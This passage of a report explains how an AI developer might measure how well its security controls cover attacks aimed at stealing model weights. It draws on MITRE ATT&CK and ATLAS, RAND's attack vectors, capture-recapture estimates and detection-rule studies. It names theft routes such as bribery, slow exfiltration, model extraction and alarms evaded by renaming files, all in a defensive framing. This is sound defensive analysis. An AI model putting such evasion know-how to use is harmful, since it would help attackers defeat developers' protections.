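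Feffer's example is a scheduled task on Windows, which attackers can use to make a program run automatically. They might create the task with a command, a script or a definition file, or by editing the system's settings database directly. All of these belong to one ATT&CK sub-technique, but a defender who monitors only the command could miss the direct edit. If a technique has eight known implementations and the defender can detect two, the catalogue shows that six are not covered.

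To build it, the Center combined ATT&CK's descriptions and examples with Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests that imitate attacks. A language model then converted this material into a standard form that records the steps of each implementation and its interactions with the system. ATT&CK includes only techniques that real attackers have used, but the tests can add ways of performing those techniques that nobody has yet reported from a real intrusion.

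Feffer gives no error rate for the language model's work, and related research suggests that someone should check it. In *TTPrint*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how to extract ATT&CK techniques from written reports about attacks. Existing methods had difficulty finding all the techniques in a report without also adding some that the report didn't support. Their approach first gathers a wide set of candidates, then narrows it by checking the evidence. Someone building a catalogue for model weights could do the same, letting a language model suggest techniques freely but including only those that a person can trace to a source or a sound argument.

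The Implementation Catalog suits attacks that leave traces on computers. It would help with many ways of copying weights from a server, but bribing an employee has no comparable sequence of system interactions. For attacks like bribery, the developer has to choose the level of detail by hand. A workable rule is to split an entry only when its parts need different defences. RAND's single entry for social engineering would then become at least two. The developer should settle such splits before scoring begins, when nobody knows which choice would make the result look better.

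### Who should see the catalogue?

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended that MITRE or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expand ATLAS into a fuller shared database. The database would combine evidence from real attacks with what research suggests is possible. One part would cover attacks on models, and the other would cover the use of models to attack other targets. Only the first part bears directly on weight theft, but the second could help to show what attackers might soon be able to do.

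Ee and colleagues also suggested reorganising ATLAS around terms that machine-learning specialists use. They proposed a new tactic for compromising the training process and considered renaming "Exfiltration" as "Model Theft" or "Model Replication". Some ways of copying a model, such as model extraction, don't remove a file from the developer's network, so ordinary tools for stopping data leaks may not catch them. This is a useful correction to the stage-by-stage method, because an assessor who looks only for outgoing files would miss such copying.

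Ee and colleagues argued that the database's owners should strongly consider restricting access, because a convenient collection of attacks could help malicious users as well as defenders. The danger is greatest when a weakness is easy to exploit but hard to fix, which they thought might be true of frontier models. They suggested sharing sensitive information within a group such as the Frontier Model Forum, or delaying publication, as security researchers do when they report a flaw to a software company and wait for a fix.

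Delaying disclosure works well for a software flaw because the delay can end once the flaw is fixed. It works less well for a general technique such as bribery, which no update can fix, or for a design weakness in AI chips, which may last until the developer replaces the hardware. Entries like these could easily stay secret permanently.

Openness has practical advantages too. MITRE relies on outsiders to report new techniques, and credits hundreds of people and organisations on its *Contribute* page. It bases ATT&CK on public references so that users can trace and judge the evidence. A catalogue that only a few large developers could see would lose much of this scrutiny, and smaller developers might never learn what they had missed. The public also could not tell whether a company that reported 90 per cent coverage had used a demanding list.

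An expanded catalogue could publish the names and definitions of attacks, which provide most of the benefit of openness. It could restrict access to details of how to carry out the attacks and which companies are exposed, since most of the danger comes from publishing those. A few entries may be too sensitive even to name, but the catalogue's owner could publish the number of such entries so that readers know the total number of attacks against which coverage is measured.

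Access alone won't make the catalogue useful. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 medium-sized and large companies in the United States, Britain and Australia. Of these, 81 per cent used ATT&CK, but only 57 per cent of respondents found it helpful for identifying gaps in their security tools, and 43 per cent had difficulty matching events on their networks to ATT&CK's tactics and techniques. Ee and colleagues therefore recommend linking each attack to possible defences. An assessor needs these links anyway before calculating coverage.

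### Estimating the attacks that nobody listed

Even a careful team will miss some attacks. If two teams list attacks separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations with a similar method, called capture and recapture. They mark and release some animals, then later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team lists 30 techniques and another lists 24, with 18 on both lists. The first team has found 18 of the second team's 24 techniques, or 75 per cent. If it has found the same share of all the techniques that exist, its 30 techniques are 75 per cent of the total:

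**estimated total = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40**

Together, the two lists contain 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different techniques, so about four are missing from both.

A developer whose controls address 27 of the 36 known techniques has 75 per cent coverage. Against the estimated total of 40, its coverage falls to 67.5 per cent if its controls stop none of the four unidentified techniques. That assumption may be too pessimistic, since an isolated network can block attacks that nobody thought of. If the controls stopped all four, coverage would be 77.5 per cent. But a developer can't show that it stops attacks nobody has identified, so the lower figure is safer to report.

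The counts are so small that minor changes to them can shift the estimate. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), a study that used the method to estimate how many causes and effects people could name, notes that the simple formula is biased for small samples. Its corrected formula gives about 41 techniques here. Decisions about duplicates matter more than this correction. If an assessor decides that two of the 18 matches between the lists each pair different techniques, the estimated total rises to 45, and the number missing from both lists rises from four to seven.

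The formula also assumes that the teams search independently and that every technique is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for security experts, who read the same reports, attend the same conferences and probably know RAND's list. Suppose there are 60 techniques, 40 of them well known and 20 so obscure that neither team would think of them. Two teams that drew 30 and 24 techniques at random from the well-known 40 would still have about 18 in common. The formula would again give a total of 40, but the developer's true coverage would be 27 of 60, or 45 per cent.

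Teams with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one team knows about computer networks and the other about bribery and burglary, their lists will barely overlap and the estimated total will be too high. The teams should therefore have different backgrounds, but each should include a mix of specialists and search for every kind of attack.

Software engineers face a similar problem. They have used capture and recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults in software documents remain undiscovered, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Briand, El Emam and colleagues later tested the method in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, using data from software professionals at NASA who had searched documents for faults. The documents included specifications for a cash machine, with 29 known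 faults, and a parking garage, with 27. For each group size, the team formed every possible group of inspectors and compared the estimated number of faults with the actual number.

The estimates were usually too low. None of the methods was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more, the best methods accounted for some faults being harder to find than others, and had a typical error of between 5 and 16 per cent. Attack techniques are less clearly defined than faults in a 17-page document, so a developer probably shouldn't expect smaller errors. This is a good reason to use at least four teams and to treat the two-team calculation as an illustration.

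With several teams, a developer can also use a method that ecologists developed to estimate how many species live in an area. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of inputs to other software to find flaws. The paper's central idea is that the rarest discoveries contain almost all the information about what remains undiscovered. If many species have turned up only once, many others probably haven't turned up at all.

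One of Böhme's formulas estimates the number of undiscovered species as the square of the number seen exactly once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. Suppose six teams list 36 different techniques in total. If eight techniques appear on only one list and another eight appear on exactly two, the estimate is 8² ÷ (2 × 8) = 4 missing techniques. A correction for small samples lowers this to just over three. If 12 techniques appeared on only one list and six on exactly two, the uncorrected estimate would be 12.

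In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested an image-processing program for a week, and each "species" was a different path through the program's code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, including 447 it had taken only once and 70 it had taken twice. According to the formula, it had found 77.6 per cent of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of about 6,370. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate correctly indicated that many paths remained, but it considerably overstated how many.

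Böhme's estimates cover only the inputs that a particular fuzzer can generate. Similarly, teams of experts can estimate only how many attacks people like them could think of. According to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), Böhme and colleagues later showed that existing methods significantly underestimated the risk of undiscovered bugs when a fuzzer uses its past results to guide its search. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) was still proposing ways to check how reliable the species estimates are.

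*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture and recapture for fuzzing, arguing that researchers can't always tell whether two crashes come from the same flaw and that the samples aren't independent. Both objections apply to lists of attacks, perhaps with more force, because the samples are small and the experts have learned from one another. Using several language models as extra teams wouldn't make the samples independent, since the models learn from much of the same public text. A developer should therefore treat the estimate as a warning that the catalogue is incomplete, not as the true total. It could fairly report "36 known techniques, and probably at least 40".

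### Keeping the catalogue current

Capture and recapture assumes that no animals enter or leave the population during the count. Attackers keep inventing techniques, so any estimate applies only to the date the teams made their lists. The catalogue also goes out of date, and its maintainers will learn about many new attacks late or not at all.

Better reporting would help. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked priorities for *AI Security Priorities*, placing information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The agenda calls for dedicated reporting channels and a common vocabulary. Without shared terms, two companies could describe the same attack differently, and it could appear in a catalogue twice.

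Ordinary security already has a way to share incidents without embarrassing the victims. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense and its partners analysed more than a million security events for an anonymous shared collection that records when and where attackers used ATT&CK techniques. AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous because there are so few of them, and an unusual detail about a training cluster might identify its owner. The collection also relies on events that someone has already matched to ATT&CK, so it can show which known techniques are common but could easily miss ones that aren't in ATT&CK. AI developers would need to keep their unmatched events too, since these are the most likely source of new catalogue entries.

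AI also helps attackers find software flaws, but most of these flaws won't need new entries, because a catalogue lists techniques rather than individual flaws. MITRE leaves flaws out of ATT&CK because there are too many for defenders to plan around. A hundred new flaws in the software that serves models might all belong under one existing technique.

They can still change which attackers can use that technique. If AI tools let amateurs discover zero-days, for example, RAND's denominator for that class rises from ten to 11. Coverage for a developer that covered eight of the ten would fall from 80 to 73 per cent, even though the catalogue's 38 entries hadn't changed. The attacker ratings may therefore need to be reviewed more often than the entries.

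MITRE's six-month cycle is a sensible minimum frequency for full reviews. A developer should also update the catalogue after an incident or near miss, when it creates a new kind of copy of the weights, or when it gives another system access to them. Frequent updates make scores harder to compare, so the developer should score its controls against both the old and new versions whenever the catalogue changes.

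Suppose a developer's controls initially cover 27 of the 36 techniques in a catalogue, or 75 per cent. The developer then adds controls for two more, which raises coverage to 81 per cent. Meanwhile, a new version of the catalogue adds four techniques, of which the developer's controls address one. Coverage of the new version is 30 of 40, or 75 per cent. Someone who saw only the two 75 per cent figures would miss that the developer had closed two gaps and learned of three more.

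## How is a coverage figure calculated?

After freezing its catalogue, a developer decides which controls address which entries, then chooses a formula to turn those decisions into a percentage. Every formula depends on the same decisions, so a generous judgement about one control inflates the result even when the arithmetic is correct.

### Linking controls to techniques

Published mappings already cover many pairings of controls and techniques for ordinary networks, so an assessor doesn't have to judge every pairing from scratch. A large one connects ATT&CK to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which include limiting failed login attempts and keeping an inventory of system components. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings*, the mapping contains more than 6,300 links.

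*Mapping methodology*, the guide to how the Center makes these links, describes four steps. An analyst starts with one of ATT&CK's mitigations, studies each technique that the mitigation applies to, looks for NIST controls that serve the same purpose, and records the links after a further review. In the guide's example, the mitigation is Credential Access Protection, which applies to a technique in which the attacker copies passwords, or scrambled versions of them, out of an operating system. The analyst links this technique to six controls: access enforcement, restrictions on information flow, a baseline configuration, secure settings, vulnerability scanning and system monitoring.

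A link means only that the control may prevent the technique from succeeding. The method records whether a link exists, not how effective the control is. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, note that a link doesn't show whether the control stops the technique fully or partly, or whether it works only in combination with other controls. For example, they describe a limit on failed logins as mitigating Brute Force, although account lockout directly addresses only one of that technique's four sub-techniques.

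The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also had to decide which controls to consider. Its *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* leaves out nine of NIST's 20 control families, including staff training, audit, incident response, personnel security and physical protection. The Center wanted technical measures that stop particular attack techniques, and gives putting a system in a locked room as an example of what it didn't want.

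That choice is reasonable for a mapping to ATT&CK, which mostly describes what attackers do on computers. It is a poor fit for model weights, because 12 of RAND's 38 attack vectors are physical attacks or attempts to influence people. Vetting administrators, guarding server rooms and searching bags at the door would add no links to the mapping. Anyone who uses it for weights needs to add links for those measures by hand.

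The Center also excluded controls that only monitor attackers, since noticing an attack doesn't by itself stop it. But in Rahman and Williams's results, system monitoring is linked to more techniques than any other control. Presumably the analysts thought monitoring often leads someone to intervene in time. An assessor who doubts this about a particular developer, perhaps because nobody reads the alerts at night, should remove those links.

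Mappings also fall behind ATT&CK's twice-yearly updates, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best defense is a security capability mapped to attack* (2024) acknowledges. The Center's *Mappings Explorer* has offered the NIST mapping for five versions of ATT&CK, from 8.2 to 14.1. If an assessor uses an old mapping with the newest version of ATT&CK, every technique added since counts as a gap only because no analyst has looked at it yet. It is safer to use the version that the mapping was made for and to report the newer techniques separately.

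The backlog may shrink. In January 2026, MITRE (2026) released a mapping between ATT&CK and the Cloud Controls Matrix, a set of controls for cloud systems. This mapping could help developers that keep weights on rented servers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also planned to use AI in 2026 to keep its mappings current.

### The highest possible score

Rahman and Williams used the links for ATT&CK version 10 to compare 298 NIST controls with 188 techniques. Only 101 of the controls were linked to any technique, and 53 techniques had no linked control. An organisation that put all 298 controls in place would therefore cover 135 of the 188 techniques, or 72 per cent. A company that reported 65 per cent on this basis would be 7 percentage points below the maximum, but its board might think it was 35 points below.

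Part of the shortfall arises because the Center left out techniques that come before the attacker gains entry. Seventeen of the 188 techniques are preparations of this kind, such as researching the target or acquiring servers. Rahman and Williams consider it practically infeasible to develop controls against these, because the attacker isn't yet operating on the victim's systems. Only one of the 17 has a link, through a technique for tricking people into revealing information. Without the other 16, the ceiling would be 135 of 172, or 78 per cent.

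Another 19 of the techniques without links belong to Discovery, the tactic in which an intruder learns what is on a system. Attackers can do this with ordinary features of the operating system, which makes it hard to prevent. Rahman and Williams found that 36 per cent of the attackers in their data searched through files and directories, a technique with no link to any control. An intruder at an AI developer would probably do the same to find the weights. The developer might still notice the search, but being able to do so wouldn't raise its coverage figure under this mapping.

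The study's most quoted kind of result, a short list of priorities, needs careful interpretation. Rahman and Williams scored the 101 controls on six measures, then used a clustering algorithm to sort them by similarity into a group of 20 and a group of 81. Together, the 20 controls are linked to 134 of the 135 techniques that are linked to any control. The other 81 are linked to 111 techniques, all but one of which are also linked to the 20.

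| Controls in place | Techniques with at least one link | Coverage of all 188 |
|---|---|---|
| System monitoring alone | 120 | 64% |
| The group of 20 | 134 | 71% |
| All 298 | 135 | 72% |

A company could apparently get most of the maximum score with one control, and adding the last 278 would raise its score by half a percentage point. This is mainly because once a technique has one link, a second control adds nothing to the score, even if the first is weak or likely to fail. The 20 controls are a sensible starting point for a company that has none, which is how Rahman and Williams recommend using them. A smaller group might also reach 134 techniques, because the algorithm grouped controls by similarity and didn't search for the smallest set.

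### SAFE-AI's mapping for AI threats

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report, linked the same NIST catalogue to threats against AI systems, many of which they took from ATLAS. They identified 100 controls that AI might affect. For each threat, they list the relevant controls separately for four parts of the system:

- the environment, meaning the network, computing and storage
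- the AI platform, meaning the operating system and other software
- the model
- the data used to train and tune it.

The threat closest to weight theft is "model exposure", which includes extracting a trained model directly and gathering enough information to build an equivalent copy. Kressel and colleagues list 15 controls against it. Many apply to more than one part of the system, so the 15 controls fill 36 places in the table. Access enforcement, for example, appears under all four parts. Listing it under each part is more informative than a single tick, because a developer might enforce access rules strictly on its model storage but not on its serving software, and an assessor using the table would have to record the difference.

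The table also has a column for "residual risk", the danger that remains after the controls are in place. For model exposure, Kressel and colleagues mention leaks through academic papers and authorised use of the system. For the corruption or destruction of models, they warn that access controls don't address insiders. These notes give an assessor a reason to withhold full credit, but no figure for how much to deduct.

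The two MITRE mappings differ in scope. Kressel and colleagues list two audit controls as protection for the model itself, while the Center excluded the whole audit family. A developer that improved its logs could therefore raise its coverage under Kressel and colleagues' mapping but not under the Center's.

SAFE-AI has some problems as a basis for a coverage percentage. Its row for model exposure refers to only one ATLAS technique, extraction through the interface that answers users' queries. The row's description also covers direct theft through software flaws and weak access controls, which is a separate technique in ATLAS. Someone who counted coverage by ATLAS technique could easily record protection against direct theft under the wrong technique. SAFE-AI's links to ATLAS are also probably incomplete, because SAFE-AI dates from April 2025. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense reports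 that one phase of its work on ATLAS, which concluded with the April 2026 updates, helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and ATLAS now has monthly releases.

### Two security programmes, one catalogue

An invented catalogue of ten techniques, spread across three stages of a theft, shows how much a coverage figure depends on the formula. A checkpoint is a version of the weights saved during training.

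| Stage | Technique | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | T1: stolen staff credentials | Covered | – |
| Entry | T2: exposed service | Covered | – |
| Entry | T3: compromised supplier | Covered | – |
| Entry | T4: insider | – | – |
| Reaching the weights | T5: raised privileges | Covered | – |
| Reaching the weights | T6: unprotected checkpoint | Covered | – |
| Reaching the weights | T7: server management network | – | – |
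| Removal | T8: direct upload | Covered | Covered |
| Removal | T9: slow transfer | Covered | Covered |
| Removal | T10: physical removal | – | Covered |

Programme A spreads its controls across the whole attack. Programme B spends everything on stopping the weights from leaving.

Rahman and Williams define seven measures for a single control. To score a whole programme, an assessor can treat it as one large control that addresses everything its individual controls address. The simplest measure, technique coverage, is the number of techniques linked to the control. Dividing that number by the number of techniques in the catalogue gives the basic coverage fraction.

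Programme A scores 7 ÷ 10, or 70 per cent, and Programme B scores 30 per cent. Anyone can check these results against the list, but because every item counts equally, stopping an upload of the model weights adds as much to the score as fixing one exposed service.

#### Coverage by stage

Tactic coverage applies the same fraction within one tactic, or here within one stage. Programme A addresses three of the four entry techniques and two of the three in each later stage. Programme B addresses nothing in the first two stages and everything in the last. Mean tactic coverage is the average across the stages:

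**Programme A = (75% + 67% + 67%) ÷ 3 = 69%**

**Programme B = (0% + 0% + 100%) ÷ 3 = 33%**

Averaging by stage stops a stage with many techniques from dominating the score. This hardly changes the result for ten techniques, but it can change it a lot for ATT&CK. In the version that Rahman and Williams used, the stage for hiding from defenders had 40 techniques and the stage for removing data had nine, so hiding counted more than four times as much under plain technique coverage.

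The mean removes that imbalance but assumes that all stages deserve equal weight. A developer might reasonably disagree, since anyone who copies the weight files has to get them out but may have several ways in. Techniques that serve more than one tactic also count more than once. The 188 techniques in the study fill 218 places across the 14 tactics, so a control that addresses a multi-purpose technique counts toward coverage in each place.

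The separate stage scores are more useful than their mean. Programme B's mean of 33 per cent could describe a programme that is weak at every stage, but its stage scores of 0, 0 and 100 per cent show that the developer relies on a single stage. None of these figures shows whether the uncovered techniques form a complete route to the weights.

#### Coverage against a particular attacker

Suppose criminals can use only T1, T2, T6 and T8. An assessor can limit the calculation to those four:

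**coverage against an attacker = techniques the attacker uses that the programme addresses ÷ all techniques the attacker uses**

Programme A covers all four and scores 100 per cent, while Programme B covers only direct upload and scores 25 per cent. A developer that worries mainly about criminals learns much more from this comparison than from scores of 70 and 30 per cent.

The result depends heavily on what the assessor thinks criminals can do. The list above leaves out insiders, but RAND's experts gave bribery a feasibility score of 4 out of 5 for the attacker class that includes criminal gangs. If a gang could bribe an employee, T4 would belong on the list and Programme A's coverage would fall from 100 to 80 per cent without any change in its defences.

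Rahman and Williams average this fraction across many attackers and call the result adversary technique coverage. They used ATT&CK's records of 669 "adversary entities", but 544 of these were pieces of malware and only 125 were criminal groups, so the average mostly describes malware. No comparable record exists for the theft of model weights, so an assessor would have to write the attacker profiles from expert judgement.

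They also define adversary coverage, a much easier test that counts an attacker as soon as the programme addresses any one of its techniques:

**adversary coverage = attackers with at least one technique addressed ÷ all attackers**

If the assessor considers the criminals and a state agency that can use all ten techniques, Programmes A and B both score 100 per cent. The measure can show that a control is relevant to many attackers, but it is far too lenient for judging a programme. In Rahman and Williams's data, system monitoring alone addresses at least one technique for 98 per cent of attackers and an average of 71 per cent of each attacker's techniques. The 20 controls in their priority group together score 98 and 72 per cent on the same two measures.

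Rahman and Williams concluded that technique coverage was the most important of their measures because the same eight controls ranked highest on almost all of them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the other measures mostly count the same links again, so an error in the mapping would affect all of them.

### Spare controls

None of the formulas so far changes if a developer adds a second control against the same technique. Rahman and Williams measure this kind of backup with control redundancy. For each technique that a control addresses, the assessor counts the other controls that also address it, then takes the average:

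**redundancy of a control = total number of alternatives across its techniques ÷ number of its techniques**

Suppose Programme A consists of four controls. The last column shows its technique coverage if one of them stops working.

| Control | Techniques addressed | Redundancy | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifactor login | T1 | 1.00 | 70% |
| Access monitoring | T1, T5, T6 | 0.33 | 50% |
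| Software and supplier checks | T2, T3 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | T8, T9 | 0.00 | 50% |

Multifactor login has a backup, because access monitoring also addresses stolen credentials. If any one of the other three controls fails, the programme's coverage falls by 20 percentage points. The original figure of 70 per cent does not show this, so a developer would do well to publish the lowest figure in the last column as well. Programme A's published result would then read "70 per cent, or at least 50 per cent after any single failure".

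The redundancy formula assumes that the controls linked to a technique can substitute for one another. In the NIST mapping, the technique of finding unsecured passwords and keys has links to 35 controls, more than any other technique, so the formula treats each of those controls as having 34 substitutes. But Rahman and Williams also say that stopping a technique with many links may require several controls together. In that case, losing one of the 35 could matter a great deal. The links don't show whether the controls are alternatives or are needed together.

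Even controls that are true alternatives may fail together. If multifactor login and access monitoring rely on the same identity system, an attacker who takes over that system defeats both, but the table would still show a redundancy of 1.00. An assessor should therefore count a control as a spare only after checking that it can work when the other has failed.

### Weighting by risk

A developer that considers some techniques more dangerous can give them more weight:

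**risk-weighted coverage = total weight of the techniques addressed ÷ total weight of all techniques**

The hard part is choosing the weights. Suppose an assessor gives stolen credentials (T1) a weight of 5 and every other technique a weight of 1. The total weight is 14, and Programme A covers 11, or 79 per cent. If the assessor instead gives the 5 to insiders (T4), Programme A covers 7 of 14, or 50 per cent. Programme B scores 21 per cent either way. An assessor who knows which techniques a programme covers can greatly raise or lower its score by choosing which one to weight heavily.

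Rahman and Williams reduce this freedom by calculating risk from data. They multiply a technique's likelihood by its severity. Likelihood is the share of recorded attackers that use the technique. Severity depends on how attackers combine it with others:

**severity = C × e^(−h/8)**

C is the number of tactics whose techniques attackers use alongside this technique. For each of those tactics, the assessor finds the probability that an attacker who uses this technique also uses one from that tactic. The assessor then subtracts each probability from 1 and averages the results to get h.

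Their example uses two real criminal groups. Both run commands through a computer's built-in command tools, so the likelihood of that technique is 1. They combine it with techniques from four tactics, each with a probability of 0.5, so h is 0.5 and the severity is 4 × e^(−0.5/8), or about 3.76. With a likelihood of 1, the risk is also 3.76. Only one of the groups uses phishing, which tricks people into opening a message or a link, so its likelihood is 0.5. Phishing appears alongside techniques from one tactic with a probability of 1, so its severity is 1 and its risk is 0.5. A control that addresses both techniques mitigates a risk of 4.26. Dividing that figure by the total risk of all the techniques in a catalogue would turn it into a percentage.

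Since h lies between 0 and 1, the exponential in this formula lies between 0.88 and 1, so severity is close to a count of tactics. The count shows how versatile a technique is, which is useful for ranking controls, but it doesn't measure harm. Copying a frontier model's weights and copying an old newsletter would have the same severity if attackers combined them with the same tactics.

Likelihood is a bigger problem for AI developers, because ATT&CK's records contain no confirmed thefts of model weights. Using the frequencies of ordinary break-ins would give common criminal methods most of the weighting and rare state operations very little. A developer could use RAND's feasibility scores instead, but those estimate whether an attempt would succeed, not how often anyone would try. It is probably most honest to calculate coverage with several plausible weightings and publish the range. For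 Programme A, the two weightings above would give a range of 50 to 79 per cent.

### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

All the formulas above still treat each technique as either covered or not. The method that Feffer describes for MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense replaces that yes or no with a fraction:

**implementation coverage = known implementations that the defender can detect ÷ all known implementations**

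An organisation that detects two of a technique's eight known implementations has implementation coverage of 25 per cent. Two organisations could both mark the technique green on a chart even if one detects a single implementation and the other detects all eight. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows security logs, likewise concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of detection.

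A developer can combine these fractions into one figure for a programme by averaging them or by pooling the implementations. Suppose the stolen credentials technique has two known implementations and the developer detects both, while direct upload has eight and the developer detects two. The average of the two fractions is 62.5 per cent. Pooling the implementations gives 4 out of 10, or 40 per cent. Averaging gives each technique equal weight, whereas pooling gives more weight to techniques that researchers have divided into more implementations. Averaging is probably safer, since the number of known implementations partly reflects how much research a technique has attracted.

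The fraction also measures only detection. A developer whose weight servers have no outside connection might prevent all eight kinds of direct upload without having a rule that detects any of them. An assessor should report prevention alongside implementation coverage, because otherwise such a developer would appear to have no protection.

#### How easily can an attacker avoid the alarm?

A detection is of limited value if an attacker can avoid it with a trivial change, so the method scores each detection's robustness. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page describes robustness as the effort an attacker needs to evade the detection. An alarm triggered by a particular file name has low robustness because the attacker can rename the file.

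*Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, ranks signals on five levels. Level 3 includes signals tied to tools that already exist on the system, level 4 includes signals central to some implementations of a technique, and level 5 includes signals that no implementation can avoid producing. A separate scale records which layer of the computer produces the signal, because an attacker may be able to bypass some sensors and not others.

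The volume of outgoing data is a fairly good example of a robust signal for the theft of model weights. An attacker who uploads a full copy directly has to move terabytes, whichever program does the copying, so an alarm on total volume would be harder to evade than one on the name of a file-transfer program. The attacker could still switch to a slow transfer, which is a separate technique in the invented catalogue. A high robustness score applies only to the technique being scored.

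#### How many alarms are real?

A detection's precision is the share of the events it flags that are malicious. The Center's definitions pair precision with recall, the share of malicious events that the detection catches. Raising one often lowers the other. For example, a sensitive alarm on large transfers might catch every theft but also flag so many backups that staff stop checking its alerts.

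Suppose a developer makes 1,000 legitimate large transfers in a month and a security team stages ten mock thefts. The alarm flags nine of the thefts and 20 of the legitimate transfers:

**recall = 9 ÷ 10 = 90%**

**precision = 9 ÷ (9 + 20) = 31%**

If the team had staged one theft and the alarm had caught it, precision would have been 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent, with the same alarm and the same 20 false alarms. In a month with no theft, precision would be zero. Real weight thefts are rare enough that a precision figure means little unless the developer also gives the number of attacks in the test. A board may find the number of false alarms per month easier to interpret.

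Some actions are hard to classify even when the alarm works. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique ambiguous if the usual records don't show whether the person using it has malicious intent. Copying a checkpoint at an AI developer could easily be ambiguous, because researchers do it as part of their jobs. The Center recommends adding context, such as what happened before and after. For a checkpoint, this might include whether the researcher was working on that model and where the copy went next.

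#### Automating the score

The Center's Detection Coverage Calculator automates much of this work. It reads detection rules written in Sigma, a shared format, and identifies the computer records each rule needs. It then compares the rules with the Center's Implementation Catalog and calculates implementation coverage, robustness and precision. Feffer presents these results separately, which is sensible because a rule that detects all eight implementations but produces thousands of false alarms needs a different repair from a precise rule that detects only one.

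The calculator takes its robustness and precision scores from a "scoring dictionary" of standard values for each type of record. This makes scores consistent between organisations and saves analysts from judging every rule. However, it also makes the precision score a general estimate, not a measurement of how often an alarm is correct on a particular developer's network. For example, a large transfer at midnight might be highly suspicious at a law firm but routine at a company that copies checkpoints between data centres overnight.

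Feffer describes detailed links to records from Windows security logs and Sysmon, a monitoring tool. AI clusters generally run Linux, so a developer would need equivalent links for its own systems before using the calculator on the servers that hold its weights. The developer would also need its own precision values, which it could estimate by running each rule on several weeks of normal activity and counting the false alarms.

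## Does an attack marked as covered actually get detected or stopped?

A mark in a coverage table is a prediction that a control would work against an attack. Researchers have checked many of these predictions for software that detects intruders on corporate networks, and the software often performed worse than predicted. A developer can run the same checks on the controls around its model weights, although the percentages from corporate networks mostly don't apply to those controls.

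### What detection products claim to cover

Endpoint detection products monitor individual computers for signs of an intruder. They rely largely on detection rules, which are searches for particular activity, such as a program deleting the system's logs. The vendor's analysts usually label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques they think it detects. A customer can count the labelled techniques and report the total as coverage.

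In October 2022, Virkud and colleagues collected the rules of three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) and a public set that volunteers had written in the Sigma format. They left out commercial rules that the vendors had marked as outdated or unfinished, then compared the remaining rules' labels with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK.

| Rule set | Rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage with high-risk rules only |
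|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma (volunteers) | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | Not comparable |

The last column counts only rules that the vendor scored as high risk, based on both how likely an alert is to be a real attack and how much damage the attack could do. A low-risk rule may still work well against a minor attack, so the drop to about a quarter doesn't mean that half of the covered techniques go undetected. When Virkud and colleagues filtered Splunk's rules by likelihood alone, coverage fell only to 46 per cent. But busy analysts are likely to investigate low-risk alerts last, so a technique with only low-risk rules could easily go unnoticed.

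Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three commercial products. Three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of these techniques to work out why, and found more than one reason for some of them.

| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The known ways to detect it work badly | 21 | Malware that runs only under conditions the attacker chose |
| It targets systems other than the monitored computers | 13 | Compromised cloud servers |
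| It depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Stolen access tokens |
| ATT&CK's advice on detecting it is vague | 9 | Data taken from configuration stores |
| It happens on someone else's platform | 8 | Researching the target on social media |
| Detection requires tracing a chain of events | 4 | Changes to cloud infrastructure |
| It involves hardware or firmware | 3 | Added devices |
| It involves removable media | 3 | Data copied from a USB drive |
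| It relies on human behaviour | 1 | Tricking staff into revealing information |
| Unknown | 2 | Reading a browser's stored information |

Some of these techniques would help someone steal model weights, particularly those involving access tokens, cloud servers and added hardware. A developer would need other controls for them, such as disabling USB ports on its servers. The reasons may also have changed since 2022. For 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row, MITRE had warned in its ATT&CK notes that the suggested detection was ineffective, and in October 2025 it replaced those notes with more structured "detection strategies".

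The products did especially badly at detecting the removal of data from a network, the stage that matters most for weights. ATT&CK listed nine techniques for this stage. Together the three products covered four of them, and only one was covered by all three. Of the 14 tactics, only the two that describe an attacker's preparations had a lower share of techniques covered by the products combined.

### One attack, several labels

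Even where a rule exists, its technique label depends on who wrote it. Virkud and colleagues searched the commercial rules for named threats, such as a piece of malware, a criminal group or a software flaw, and found 37 threats that appeared in at least two products. The products attached 296 technique labels to these threats, and 37 of those labels (12.5 per cent) matched across products. For 19 of the threats, no two products shared a label.

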